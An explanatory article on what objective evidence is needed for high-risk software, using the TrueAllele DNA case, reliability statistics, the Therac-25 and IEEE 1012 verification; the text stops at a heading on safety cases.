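# Objective evidence for high-risk software, and who must prove that its results cannot be manipulated

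## What counts as high-risk software and what it means to prove it sound

High-risk software, which engineers usually call safety-critical, is software whose failure can kill people, damage their health, deprive them of liberty, or do them comparable harm. Flight controls and reactor systems are familiar examples. Before engineers switch such software on, they require positive evidence that it does what it must. The absence of known faults is not enough. Forensic laboratories now use software whose output can help send a person to prison. For that software, the courts' rules on who has to prove what apply alongside the engineers' demand for evidence.

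### From the gun to the courtroom

In October 2019, police in Pennsylvania searched a house and found a handgun in a bag that also held Hunter Anderson's ID. Prosecutors charged Anderson with possessing a gun as a felon, so the case depended on whether the gun was his. Two court opinions describe what happened to the evidence, one by Brann (2023) for the trial court in *United States v. Anderson* and one by Bove (2026) for the federal appeals court in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*.

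Police swabbed the gun and took a DNA sample from Anderson. The state police laboratory extracted the DNA, copied selected stretches of it until there was enough to measure, and recorded the measurements in data files. At each of these stretches, called a locus, a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats differs between people. Each version of a locus is called an allele. One person normally has two alleles at a locus, so three or more suggest a mixture of DNA from different people. The gun swab was a mixture, and the laboratory could not say whether it included Anderson's DNA. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Probabilistic Genotyping* (2024), Sarah Chu of Cardozo Law said that gun swabs are some of the hardest samples to interpret because they tend to hold little DNA from many people.

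The police therefore turned to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company that received the data files but never handled the biological material. Its program, TrueAllele, does probabilistic genotyping, which computes how strongly a mixed DNA profile supports the claim that a given person contributed to it. The people who run the program choose some of the settings, such as how many contributors to assume and how many times to repeat the run. TrueAllele computed a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for Anderson.

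Anderson's lawyer asked the judge to exclude that number. At a two-day hearing, the company's founder, Mark Perlin, testified for the government, and two computer scientists, Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews, testified for the defence. Brann admitted the evidence. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, was sentenced to 78 months in prison, and lost the appeal in March 2026.

A number like 11.5 trillion raises three questions: what evidence shows that the software is sound, what evidence shows that nobody altered this particular result between the swab and the courtroom, and whether the side that relies on the number or the side that doubts it must provide that evidence. Showing that the software is sound does not show that the result is unaltered, because a laboratory can run excellent software on a file that an analyst has changed. ("Analyst" here means anyone with authorised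 access to the sample, the data, the software or the report.) Jones, Farrell and Benson (2025), in *Informational Scientific Primers for Officers of the Court*, similarly tell judges that quality systems in general make errors rarer and easier to spot but do not guarantee any single result.

### What the number means

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations of the same observations. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Software validation for DNA mixture interpretation*, a British guidance document, defines it as the probability of the observations if the prosecution's proposition is true, divided by their probability if the defence's proposition is true:

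LR = P(E | Hp) / P(E | Hd)

In a simple example, the mixture shows four alleles at one locus, A, B, C and D, and the suspect has A and B. The example assumes that exactly two people contributed and that each allele makes up 10% of the alleles in the population. If the suspect and one unknown person left the DNA, the unknown person must have C and D, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02. If two unknown people left it, they can split the four alleles in six ways (the first has AB and the second CD, or the reverse, and so on). Each way has probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, for a total of 0.0024. The ratio is 0.02 / 0.0024, or about 8.3.

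A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution and a ratio below 1 favours the defence. (Bove mistakenly wrote that a "positive" ratio supports the prosecution, but no likelihood ratio is negative.) If the stain had contained only the suspect's A and B, the ratio would have been 1 / 0.02 = 50, so the mixing removed most of the evidence's strength. Software can recover some of it. If the signals for A and B are much taller than those for C and D, then whoever left more DNA probably had A and B, and the ratio for the claim that this person was the suspect rises towards 50. TrueAllele and its competitors weigh every plausible combination of genotypes in this way. Ratios from independent loci multiply, so fourteen loci at 8.3 each give about 8 trillion.

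The odds that Anderson's DNA was on the gun equal the ratio multiplied by the odds before the test, so a ratio of 11.5 trillion does not by itself make them 11.5 trillion to one. If the ratio is 1,000, and 1,000 other people were each as likely as the suspect before the test to have left the DNA, the odds are even. The ratio also does not show how the DNA got there.

Both probabilities hold only if the data file is genuine and the program works. Suppose there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a swapped sample or an altered file produces a huge ratio for a person who never touched the gun. Then the report as a whole can favour the prosecution by a factor of at most 10,000, whatever ratio the program printed. Past a certain point, a larger ratio adds nothing, and the strength of the evidence depends on how well people have excluded faults and alterations.

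### Why engineers put forensic software in this class

IEEE-USA, which represents about 150,000 American engineers and allied professionals, made the fullest argument for the classification in a November 2021 letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The argument is based on IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software that the US Department of Defense applies to nuclear weapons systems and NASA applies to crewed spacecraft. Engineers who follow it grade each component by how likely a failure is and whether the consequences would be negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. Higher grades require more intensive checking, and the highest requires checkers who are independent of the developer. IEEE-USA classed wrongful conviction as a catastrophic consequence.

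That placement is reasonable, though less obvious than the letter suggests. The catastrophic grade covers loss of life and "extensive financial or social loss", while "major" social loss is only critical, and neither definition, as IEEE-USA quotes them, mentions prison. The grade matters because the standard calls for independent checking where catastrophic results could occasionally occur, but for critical results only where they will probably occur. IEEE-USA conceded that there is no consensus yet on the right level for DNA software. At the National Academies workshop, Matthews took the same position as the letter, that software affecting life or liberty should be checked at the highest level.

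Analysts, lawyers and jurors consider a DNA program's output before anyone is sent to prison, whereas a flight-control fault may cause a crash with little chance for anyone to intervene. But this human check is weakest on the samples for which people need the software most. Todd Bille of the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives told the same workshop that a trained analyst should know roughly what to expect from a profile and notice when the program's output does not fit. This works when a person can interpret the mixture unaided. In Anderson's case, the state laboratory had tried and failed to do so, so the police sent the files to Cybergenetics.

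The high-risk classification comes from engineering, and American courts have not adopted it. Anderson argued that the IEEE's standards should govern TrueAllele. Bove took no position on the technical merits but held that the argument gave no legal ground for exclusion.

### Faults, failures and alterations

A fault is a defect in software, its requirements or its configuration. A failure occurs when the software delivers a wrong result. A program that mishandles a rare pattern in five-person DNA mixtures contains a fault from the day it is released, but it may run for years on two-person mixtures without a failure. Bille described how a failure can go unnoticed: the program models the profile wrongly, the analyst misses the error, and the laboratory may report a wrong conclusion.

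In *Anderson*, a defence expert cited an industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Perlin replied that an error that changed a likelihood ratio was "hypothetically possible", but that extensive testing had produced none. Both can be right, because the expert was counting faults in the code and Perlin was counting failures in its results.

The Forensic Science Regulator advises laboratories to avoid entering data by hand, because people make transcription errors. The same guidance recommends giving the defence a report in a form that nobody can edit, since someone could change the results in a plain text file. It also suggests attaching a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the contents change. The first precaution addresses honest mistakes and the others address deliberate alteration, and the two problems need different evidence.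 Honest mistakes can happen at almost any step, so repeat runs and spot checks will catch some of them. Someone who alters a result on purpose can choose a step that nobody checks, and an insider often knows which step that is.

Norah Rudin, a forensic DNA consultant, told the workshop that laboratories or their analysts set the analytical threshold (the signal height below which a peak does not count) before the data go into the program, and that laboratories generally choose the hypotheses too. Either choice can change the likelihood ratio considerably. An analyst who picks a setting in good faith and one who tries several and keeps the most incriminating result can end up with the same output file. Telling them apart requires a record of the runs left out of the report.

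### What objective evidence is

The term "objective evidence" comes from quality management. ISO 9000, the international vocabulary for that field, defined it in its 2015 edition as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". (A new edition replaced the 2015 one in May 2026, as BSI's *Quality management* (2026) records.) The European Union Agency for Railways' *Objective evidence* entry reproduces the definition with its notes, according to which people can obtain such evidence by observation, measurement, test or other means, and audit evidence generally consists of records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant and verifiable. The main phrase alone is very loose, because almost any data supports something, and the word "verifiable" does the most to narrow it. A stricter working definition is recorded facts, obtained by test, measurement, analysis or inspection,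 that others can check and that bear on a stated claim.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science providers* defines validation as producing objective evidence that a method or device suits the particular use a laboratory intends. Proof that a pipette moves the right volume of liquid is little evidence that the DNA profiling it is used for works. The guidance quotes the Privy Council's warning against using an established diagnostic technique in a criminal trial without further verification. The laboratory must produce the evidence itself or review other people's for relevance, reliability and completeness, rather than simply rely on the vendor. It must then show that its own staff can make the method work.

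Perlin testified that TrueAllele had been used for more than 25 years, by about 400 organisations, and that more than 250 criminal defence teams had used it. Bove counted this towards general acceptance, which is a proper legal factor. But reputation is weak evidence of accuracy, because in casework nobody knows for certain whose DNA was on the gun, and a wrong likelihood ratio looks the same as a right one.

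Objective evidence requires test cases where the answer is known. There is no "true" likelihood ratio to check a program against, as one checks scales against a known weight, so testers use samples of known origin and see whether contributors score high and everyone else scores low. In a 2014 study, Perlin and the Virginia Department of Forensic Science compared 100 genotypes with 10,000 random profiles, a million comparisons in which the right answer was "no match", and counted the false matches. Anyone with the data can recount them. An expert's opinion may summarise such a study accurately, but a doubter needs the study itself to verify that.

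Perlin also gave the court a more impressive error rate, one in 146 trillion, for Anderson's own result. Brann rightly declined to treat it as an error rate for the method. TrueAllele itself had produced the figure by calculating how often an unrelated person would score as high as Anderson, so a fault in its mathematics could make both the ratio and the error rate wrong. Bove's opinion three years later lists the figure alongside the Virginia study without distinguishing it from an error rate for the method.

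Cybergenetics provided better evidence when it compared its own program with five unaffiliated ones on the same profiles and got similar ratios, because separate developers are less likely to have made the same coding error. But all six programs started from the same laboratory data, so they would have agreed just as well if someone had altered that data first.

### Who has to persuade whom

The party that bears the burden of proof must persuade the court of a point, and loses if the evidence is balanced. In US federal courts, the party that offers expert evidence must show that the method behind it is more likely than not reliable, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is a far higher standard. The government also only had to show that TrueAllele's method was reliable, not that the figure of 11.5 trillion was correct.

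A burden of production is the lighter duty to bring enough evidence for a point to be considered at all. Bove did not use the term, but something like it decided the argument about coding errors. The burden of proof stayed with the government, but once the government had submitted its validation studies, the defence needed evidence tying the industry's average error rate to TrueAllele. It offered none, and Bove called the objection little more than "speculation". The defence replied that it had not received the source code. One of its experts had seen TrueAllele code in an earlier case, under a protective order, and identified no specific fault in that review.

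A presumption is a rule that a court takes a fact as true until the other side brings evidence against it. Courts in England and Wales presume that computers work correctly, a rule now notorious because of the Post Office's prosecutions over its Horizon accounting system. Under such a rule, a party relying on a computer's output does not have to begin by proving anything about the computer.

In *Probabilistic DNA*, Matthews (2024) proposes making software vendors responsible for presenting evidence of independent verification and validation (checks that the software meets its written requirements and suits its intended use) before any trial. Each court would then deal with the issues particular to its own case.

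The judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the court will hear it at all. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, decides its weight, meaning how much it should count. Bove treated several of the defence's complaints as matters of weight, to be raised in cross-examination at trial. One was that Perlin had helped write seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies of TrueAllele. Anderson had pleaded guilty, so there was no trial, and no jury decided how much weight to give the 11.5 trillion figure.

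## How much a record without known faults can show

People who defend software often answer, as Mark Perlin did in *Anderson*, that extensive testing has found no error that matters. That is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely somebody was to notice a fault if there was one.

### The chance that someone would have noticed

Let f be the probability, before anyone looks, that a program contains a fault of some particular kind. Let d, the detection probability, be the chance that somebody would have noticed and reported such a fault if it was there. If nobody has reported anything, then either the program has no such fault, which has probability 1 − f, or it has one that everybody missed, which has probability f(1 − d). The chance that there is no fault, given no report, is the first of these as a share of the total:

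P(no fault | no report) = (1 − f) / (1 − f + f(1 − d))

Suppose the odds are even at the start, so f = 0.5. If d is 0.9, the absence of reports raises the chance that there is no fault from 50% to about 91%. If d is 0.1, it raises the chance to only about 53%. If nobody could have noticed the fault, the chance stays at 50% however many years pass without a report.

The result also depends on f, the prior probability of a fault. A large program almost certainly has one, and with f = 0.99, even a detection probability of d = 0.9 means that a record without known faults leaves only a 9% chance that the program has none. This is why Perlin's claim was narrower and covered only errors that change a likelihood ratio. But narrowing the claim also changes d, because users report crashes but may not notice a number that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

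More users make a clean record stronger evidence only if they would not all miss the same faults. Twenty independent checks, each with a one-in-ten chance of catching a fault, would together have an 88% chance of catching it. If none of them found it, the chance that there was no fault would rise from 50% to 89%. Twenty checks with the same blind spot provide no more evidence than one. The 250 defence teams that Perlin mentioned shared a blind spot because none of them knew the right answer.

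The formula applies to alterations as well as faults. A laboratory director who has never caught an analyst changing a file has learned very little from that if no check in the laboratory would have detected a change.

### How long a program must run without failing

Tests with known answers allow a more exact calculation. If a program fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. A program with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. For example, a program that has passed 3,000 trials in a row may still fail once in a thousand. For a 99% bound, the 3 becomes 4.6.

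For software that runs continuously, the record is measured in hours instead of trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours needed for the four safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. The last row below extends that list to one failure in a billion hours.

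| Failure rate to rule out | Level | Hours needed (95%) | Hours needed (99%) | Years for one copy (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 |
| 1 in 1 million hours | SIL 2 | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 |
| 1 in 10 million hours | SIL 3 | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | SIL 4 | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | – | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 |

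The usual limit on catastrophic failures in airliners is one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. The aviation rule they cite leaves software faults out of the calculation because, according to a draft of the certification guidance, no available method could measure them with enough confidence. The draft set no numerical requirement for them.

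*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993), examined an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy of such a system would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Butler and Finelli then looked for ways around the problem.

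One way to estimate reliability is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In a test of this method with data from six programs, finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, even if the trend continued perfectly. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures get fixed early and those that remain rarely cause failures, so each repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, testing time went up almost twelvefold while the average time to the next failure went up less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

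Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority result. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than the assumption predicts, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. TrueAllele's agreement with five other programs is therefore reassuring on ordinary mixtures but less so on the hardest ones, where different teams are most likely to go wrong in the same way.

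Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system receives only one input a day and testers can run each test in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 months. Forensic software is closer to this case than to flight control, since it runs on demand and doesn't need to go a billion hours without failing. To show that it gives a wrong result in fewer than one run in 10,000, a laboratory would need 30,000 successful runs on samples of known origin. That is a lot of work but feasible, and the harder part may be deciding whether each answer was right.

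### What a clean run implies about the next one

The 3/n rule gives a limit on how bad a program may be. A user usually wants to know something else, which is how likely the program is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answered this with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with beliefs about the failure rate, λ, and updates them on the evidence. Suppose the observer starts out thinking every failure rate equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability density for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). A program with failure rate λ survives another t hours with probability e^(−λt), and averaging this over the density gives:

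P(another t hours without failure) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a thousand hours without failure support only even odds of another thousand. They support 99% confidence in the next ten hours without failure, and about 0.1% in the next million. This is consistent with the 3/n rule, because the same density puts 95% of its weight on failure rates below 3/t₀. The rule gives a cautious limit on the failure rate, while the probability here is a forecast from the same evidence.

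An observer who starts with stronger beliefs will get a better forecast, but most of the confidence in it will come from those beliefs. Someone who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand has to more or less believe in the million hours already. A developer's good reputation isn't enough to justify that belief either. If a company's method has worked on all n of its previous projects, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it works on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successes in five projects, there is still a one-in-seven chance that it won't work on the sixth.

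Later Bayesian work tries to get more out of the same hours by asking how likely the program is to be incapable of failing at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their paper, call this the probability of perfection and argue that good development practice and mathematical proof are mainly evidence for it. Let q be this probability before the program goes into use, and let x be the chance that an imperfect program would have survived the first t hours. Then the chance of another t hours without failure is:

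(q + (1 − q)x²) / (q + (1 − q)x)

Nobody knows x, but one can assume the value that gives the worst result. With q = 0.5, the chance of another t hours without a failure is then at least 83%, instead of the even odds above. With q = 0.9, it is at least 97%. With q = 0.01, the lower bound drops to 18%, so the method is of little use for a large program that almost certainly has faults.

The conclusion then depends entirely on q, which running the program cannot measure directly, however long it runs. Assessors have to estimate q from proofs, reviews and experience with similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting the obvious statistic of how often a "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

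*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a related use of q in the design of the system. Two separate channels can each trigger the safety action, and one of them is simple enough that it may well be perfect. This structure lets the assessor bound the system's failure rate by multiplying two numbers. If the complicated channel fails once in 1,000 demands, and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails on at most about one demand in 100,000. The multiplication is valid only if the assessor's doubts about the two channels are unrelated. If both estimates depend on the same document and that document is wrong, both estimates will be wrong.

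### How the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble future use and are independent of each other, that nobody has changed the program, and that people notice its failures.

The European rocket Ariane 5 is the standard example of trials that did not resemble future use. Its engineers reused a navigation unit that had worked on Ariane 4, and they did less testing because of that record. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so on its first flight, in June 1996, one number grew too large for the software to convert. The main and backup computers both crashed, and the rocket was lost. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, suppose that the unit had worked without error on all 116 Ariane 4 missions. Even then, the different flight path would have made that record useless as evidence for Ariane 5.

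Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. They give the example of a program with a hidden maintenance mode that is switched on by an unusual combination of inputs. The combination doesn't appear in the developer's records, but if the new user's equipment occasionally produces it, the program stops doing its job. Schäbe and Braband think this requirement is too strict and hold that conditions only need to be approximately the same.

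How closely the record must match future inputs seems to depend on how ambitious the claim is. If a share e of future inputs is of a kind the record never covered, the failure rate could be as high as 3/n + e. Someone who claims one failure in a thousand can tolerate one such input in 10,000, but someone who claims one in 100 million has to show that the match is very close to exact. Users may also be wrong about what the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

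Results are not independent when many of them come from a few sources. The million comparisons in the Virginia study of TrueAllele all used the same 100 genotypes, so they are not a million independent trials. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so each run from start-up to shutdown counts as one trial. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, well over what SIL 3 requires. The customer has far fewer trials than hours, and the exact sequence of inputs in any one trial will probably never occur again.

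Changing a program restarts its failure-free record, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to become confident in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing it fail. Schäbe and Braband likewise say that engineers should usually treat a component as a different one after a bug fix. A vendor who advertises 25 years of use but releases regular updates may be adding together the records of many different programs.

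The bound of 3/n assumes that people notice every failure. If they notice only a share c of the failures, the bound rises to 3/(cn). For example, it is 30/n if they notice one failure in ten. If they notice none, there is no bound, however large n is.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) pieces together what happened from lawsuits and government files.

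An earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer and kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. AECL reused some of the Therac-20's software in the Therac-25, but relied on software in place of some of this hardware.

A cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients with a radiation machine over two years before a software fault that had been there all along caused an overdose in March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time the program did not register changes, so one part of the machine followed the new setting and another part followed the old one. It took a practised typist to make the correction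 quickly enough to trigger the fault. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose that was far too low, so she pressed the key to continue. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months afterwards.

The Therac-20 had the same fault. At the University of Chicago, fuses and breakers on a Therac-20 tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to use it. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, worked out that the students' odd ways of editing were triggering the fault, and that the interlocks were cutting the power before the beam could come on. The software had been failing for as long as the centre had owned the machine, and everyone had treated the failures as a nuisance with the fuses. The absence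 of injuries on the Therac-20 was therefore evidence for the software and the interlocks together, not evidence that the software would be safe without them.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The company's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him, he said he meant "2,700 hours of use". Even 2,700 hours without a failure would be consistent with an average of one failure every 900 hours.

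AECL's reassurances also made failures harder to notice. In February 1986 it wrote to a hospital in Yakima, Washington, that the machine could not have caused a patient's burns and there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. AECL had known about an accident in Hamilton, Ontario, since the previous July. The Yakima staff, who had no way to check, put the injury down to "cause unknown". That kept it out of the record, and the next month AECL staff told the Tyler centre that they knew of no overdoses.

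Schäbe and Braband roughly estimated that the machines had given about 50,000 treatments before the first accident and about 100,000 by early 1987. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 treatments without an accident rule out a rate above one in 17,000. Six overdoses in 100,000 treatments is also about one in 17,000. If the estimate is roughly right, an accident-free record in early June 1985 was compatible with the rate at which the machines later injured people.

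After the accidents, according to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, AECL again relied on the software's past performance, this time to justify its assumption of one failure in 10,000 hours. But it also added interlocks that did not depend on the computer, and those protect patients even if the figure is wrong.

### When operating history is good evidence

An argument from operating history, which engineers call "proven in use", can be a good one. Before a large outage in January 1990, the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. Their software was complex, but the record was good evidence because there were a great many switches, they did the same job every day, and people notice when the telephone stops working. Some protection systems in nuclear power stations come close to the ideal for another reason. They return to the same starting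 state after every use, so each demand is a separate trial.

Schäbe and Braband set three conditions for relying on such an argument: the past environment must be typical of the future one, users must be able to observe every failure and must record it, and they must record how long each unit was in use. Safety standards add further conditions. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) reports that the software's binary code and the processor chip must be identical to those used in the past, and that IEC 61508 requires a long record, for example a year or more. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, sets numerical criteria for factors such as the period of use and the failure rate.

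The amount of operating experience that standards recommend is not always enough by itself. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the European railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and a record of even minor changes. A million hours without failure rule out a rate above three failures per million hours. SIL 3 requires a rate 30 times lower, and SIL 4 requires one 300 times lower. The operating history can add to confidence at these levels, but most of the support has to come from the safety analysis and other evidence.

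A different solution is to require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms to reduce the risk further. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands, since 30,000 demands without a failure are enough to support it with 95% confidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Faster computers have made long simulated tests practical, but as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011, doubts then remain about whether the simulator is faithful and whether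 the program that marks the answers is correct.

Leveson would drop the probabilities altogether. In *The Therac-25* (2017), she writes that in every software accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, managers had believed beforehand, because of a risk calculation, that it could not happen. She prefers the rule of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which bases safety decisions only on verifiable facts, or "Objective Quality Evidence", and so excludes forecasts of failure rates. Her main evidence that this works is that the Navy used to lose a submarine every three years on average and had lost no SUBSAFE submarine in 54 years. That is itself an argument from operating history. It is a strong one because the claim is modest, the period is long, and the loss of a submarine would not go unnoticed. At the old rate, the chance of 54 years without a loss would have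 been about one in 65 million.

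## How verification, validation and safety cases produce objective evidence

A record of running without failure supports only modest claims about software, so engineers collect most of their evidence while building the software. A program can pass verification against its written requirements and still fail validation for its intended use, because the requirements may be wrong. A committee of the National Academies reported in 2007 that coding errors cause only a tiny proportion of software failures, and that mistakes in working out the requirements cause the largest share. Security holes are an exception, since most of them are coding errors.

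IEEE 1012 sets out what checkers should do at each stage of a project. The current edition, published in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025), covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. The 2004 edition (IEEE, 2005) covers only software and describes the steps and levels explained here. In that edition, checkers work alongside the developers from the start instead of waiting for a finished product.

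### One requirement, from its text to a test result

Suppose AECL had applied this process to the editing fault in the Therac-25. A testable requirement might be: "After the operator changes a treatment setting, the beam must stay off until every part of the machine matches the setting on the screen." "The machine must be safe to use" is not testable, because no result would show that the machine had failed it. Checkers evaluate each requirement in writing, which can reveal gaps and contradictions before anyone writes code.

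Hazard analysis starts from a possible harm and works back to its causes. Here the harm is that the powerful beam meant for X-rays comes on while part of the machine is set up for electrons. One possible cause is that the operator corrects a setting while the magnets are still moving. The analysis produces a list of hazards, their causes and the requirements that control them, which helps analysts find missing requirements. They will still miss any cause they exclude in advance, as AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis.

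The project then gives each part of the software an integrity level, which determines how much checking it gets. IEEE's example scheme has four levels:

| Level | Consequences if the software goes wrong | Can anything limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Grave: death, loss of the system, economic or social loss | No |
| 3 | Serious: permanent injury, major loss of function, economic or social impact | Partly or completely |
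| 2 | Minor | Completely |
| 1 | Negligible | No need |

IEEE's *System, Software, and Hardware Verification and Validation* (2016) kept four levels. Projects may use a different scheme, such as one that accounts for the likelihood of failure.

The Therac-25's beam control would be at level 4, because a radiation dose cannot be undone. In the older Therac-20, separate circuits cut the power when the same fault occurred, so the same code arguably belonged at level 3. When AECL left some of that hardware out of the Therac-25, both the level and the amount of checking should have gone up. At level 4, the hazard analysis might be a formal document that considers failures in individual modules. At level 3, it might be an informal part of a design review and cover only significant failures. A compiler or other tool that translates the code gets the same level as the code. The checkers must record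 their reasons for each level, so an outsider can see whether somebody chose a low one to save work.

In verification, reviewers trace each requirement through the design, the code that implements it and the tests. This can reveal requirements that nobody has implemented and code that serves no requirement. A reviewer who traced this requirement would have to find the routine that handles the operator's corrections, and might notice that it ignored them while the magnets were moving. Reviewers file an anomaly report when something departs from what they expected.

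Before running a test, the tester writes down the inputs and the expected result. For the Therac-25, the tester selects X-rays, changes to electrons and returns to the bottom of the screen after one second, then repeats this with two seconds, and so on up to twelve. The expected result is that the beam never comes on while the settings disagree. The machine would have failed most of the runs under eight seconds and passed the rest, so a tester who always typed slowly would have recorded only passes. A good test report therefore gives the software version, the exact inputs and timing, the expected result and the actual one, so that someone else can repeat the test and see which cases the tester never tried.

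Validation can catch faults that verification can't. The committee's full report, the National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), distinguishes a requirement R, which describes the physical world, from a specification S, which describes how the software behaves towards the equipment and people around it. An assumption A about that environment has to fill the gap:

S and A together guarantee R

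An Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy winds in September 1993. Its software blocked reverse thrust unless both main landing gears were under compression, which was the designers' test for being on the ground. The aircraft aquaplaned for nine seconds before reverse thrust was available, overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software met its specification, S. The requirement, R, was to block reverse thrust only in the air, but the assumption, A, that an aircraft on the ground always has both gears compressed, was false. Validation therefore has to list such assumptions and give the evidence for each. It also has to include realistic users, such as the beginners in Chicago whose odd editing blew the Therac-20's fuses.

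Any later change can make this evidence out of date, just as it restarts a failure-free record. According to the National Research Council, a change in one place can affect untouched code elsewhere, sometimes just because the developers recompiled it. Under IEEE 1012, checkers assess every proposed change for new hazards and any effect on the integrity level, then decide which checks to repeat. Repeating old tests can reveal faults that a repair has introduced. Change records connect each test result to a version of the program, and without them a laboratory can't show that the version it uses is the one that passed.

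Software's surroundings can change even when the software doesn't. Suppose a factory's protection system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and its designers expect ten demands a year, or at most one failure every 100 years. If the factory turns out to make 200 demands a year, the system could fail as often as once every five years, even though the software is as reliable per demand as the designers claimed. In such a case, the National Research Council advises taking the system out of service, or protecting it in some other way, until the developers have reworked the evidence.

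### Who does the checking

IEEE defines independent verification and validation as verification and validation done by an organisation that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Technical independence means the checkers work out for themselves how the system should behave, since they might otherwise inherit the developer's misunderstandings. Managerial independence lets them choose what to examine and report what they find without the developer's approval. Financial independence means the developer can't cut their budget in response to unwelcome findings.

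Matthews, who wants such checks for DNA software, said the underlying question is who decides what is "good enough". Defence lawyers have also demanded these checks, for example in the New Jersey Office of the Public Defender's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025).

Standards in other industries also require stricter checks for more dangerous software. DO-178C, for aircraft software, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At level A, testers have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. IEC 61508, unlike IEEE 1012, sets a target failure rate for each of its four levels. It also requires more independence as the level rises, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest. In 2023 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration asks medical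 device makers for fuller documentation if a software fault could kill or seriously injure someone.

### The safety case

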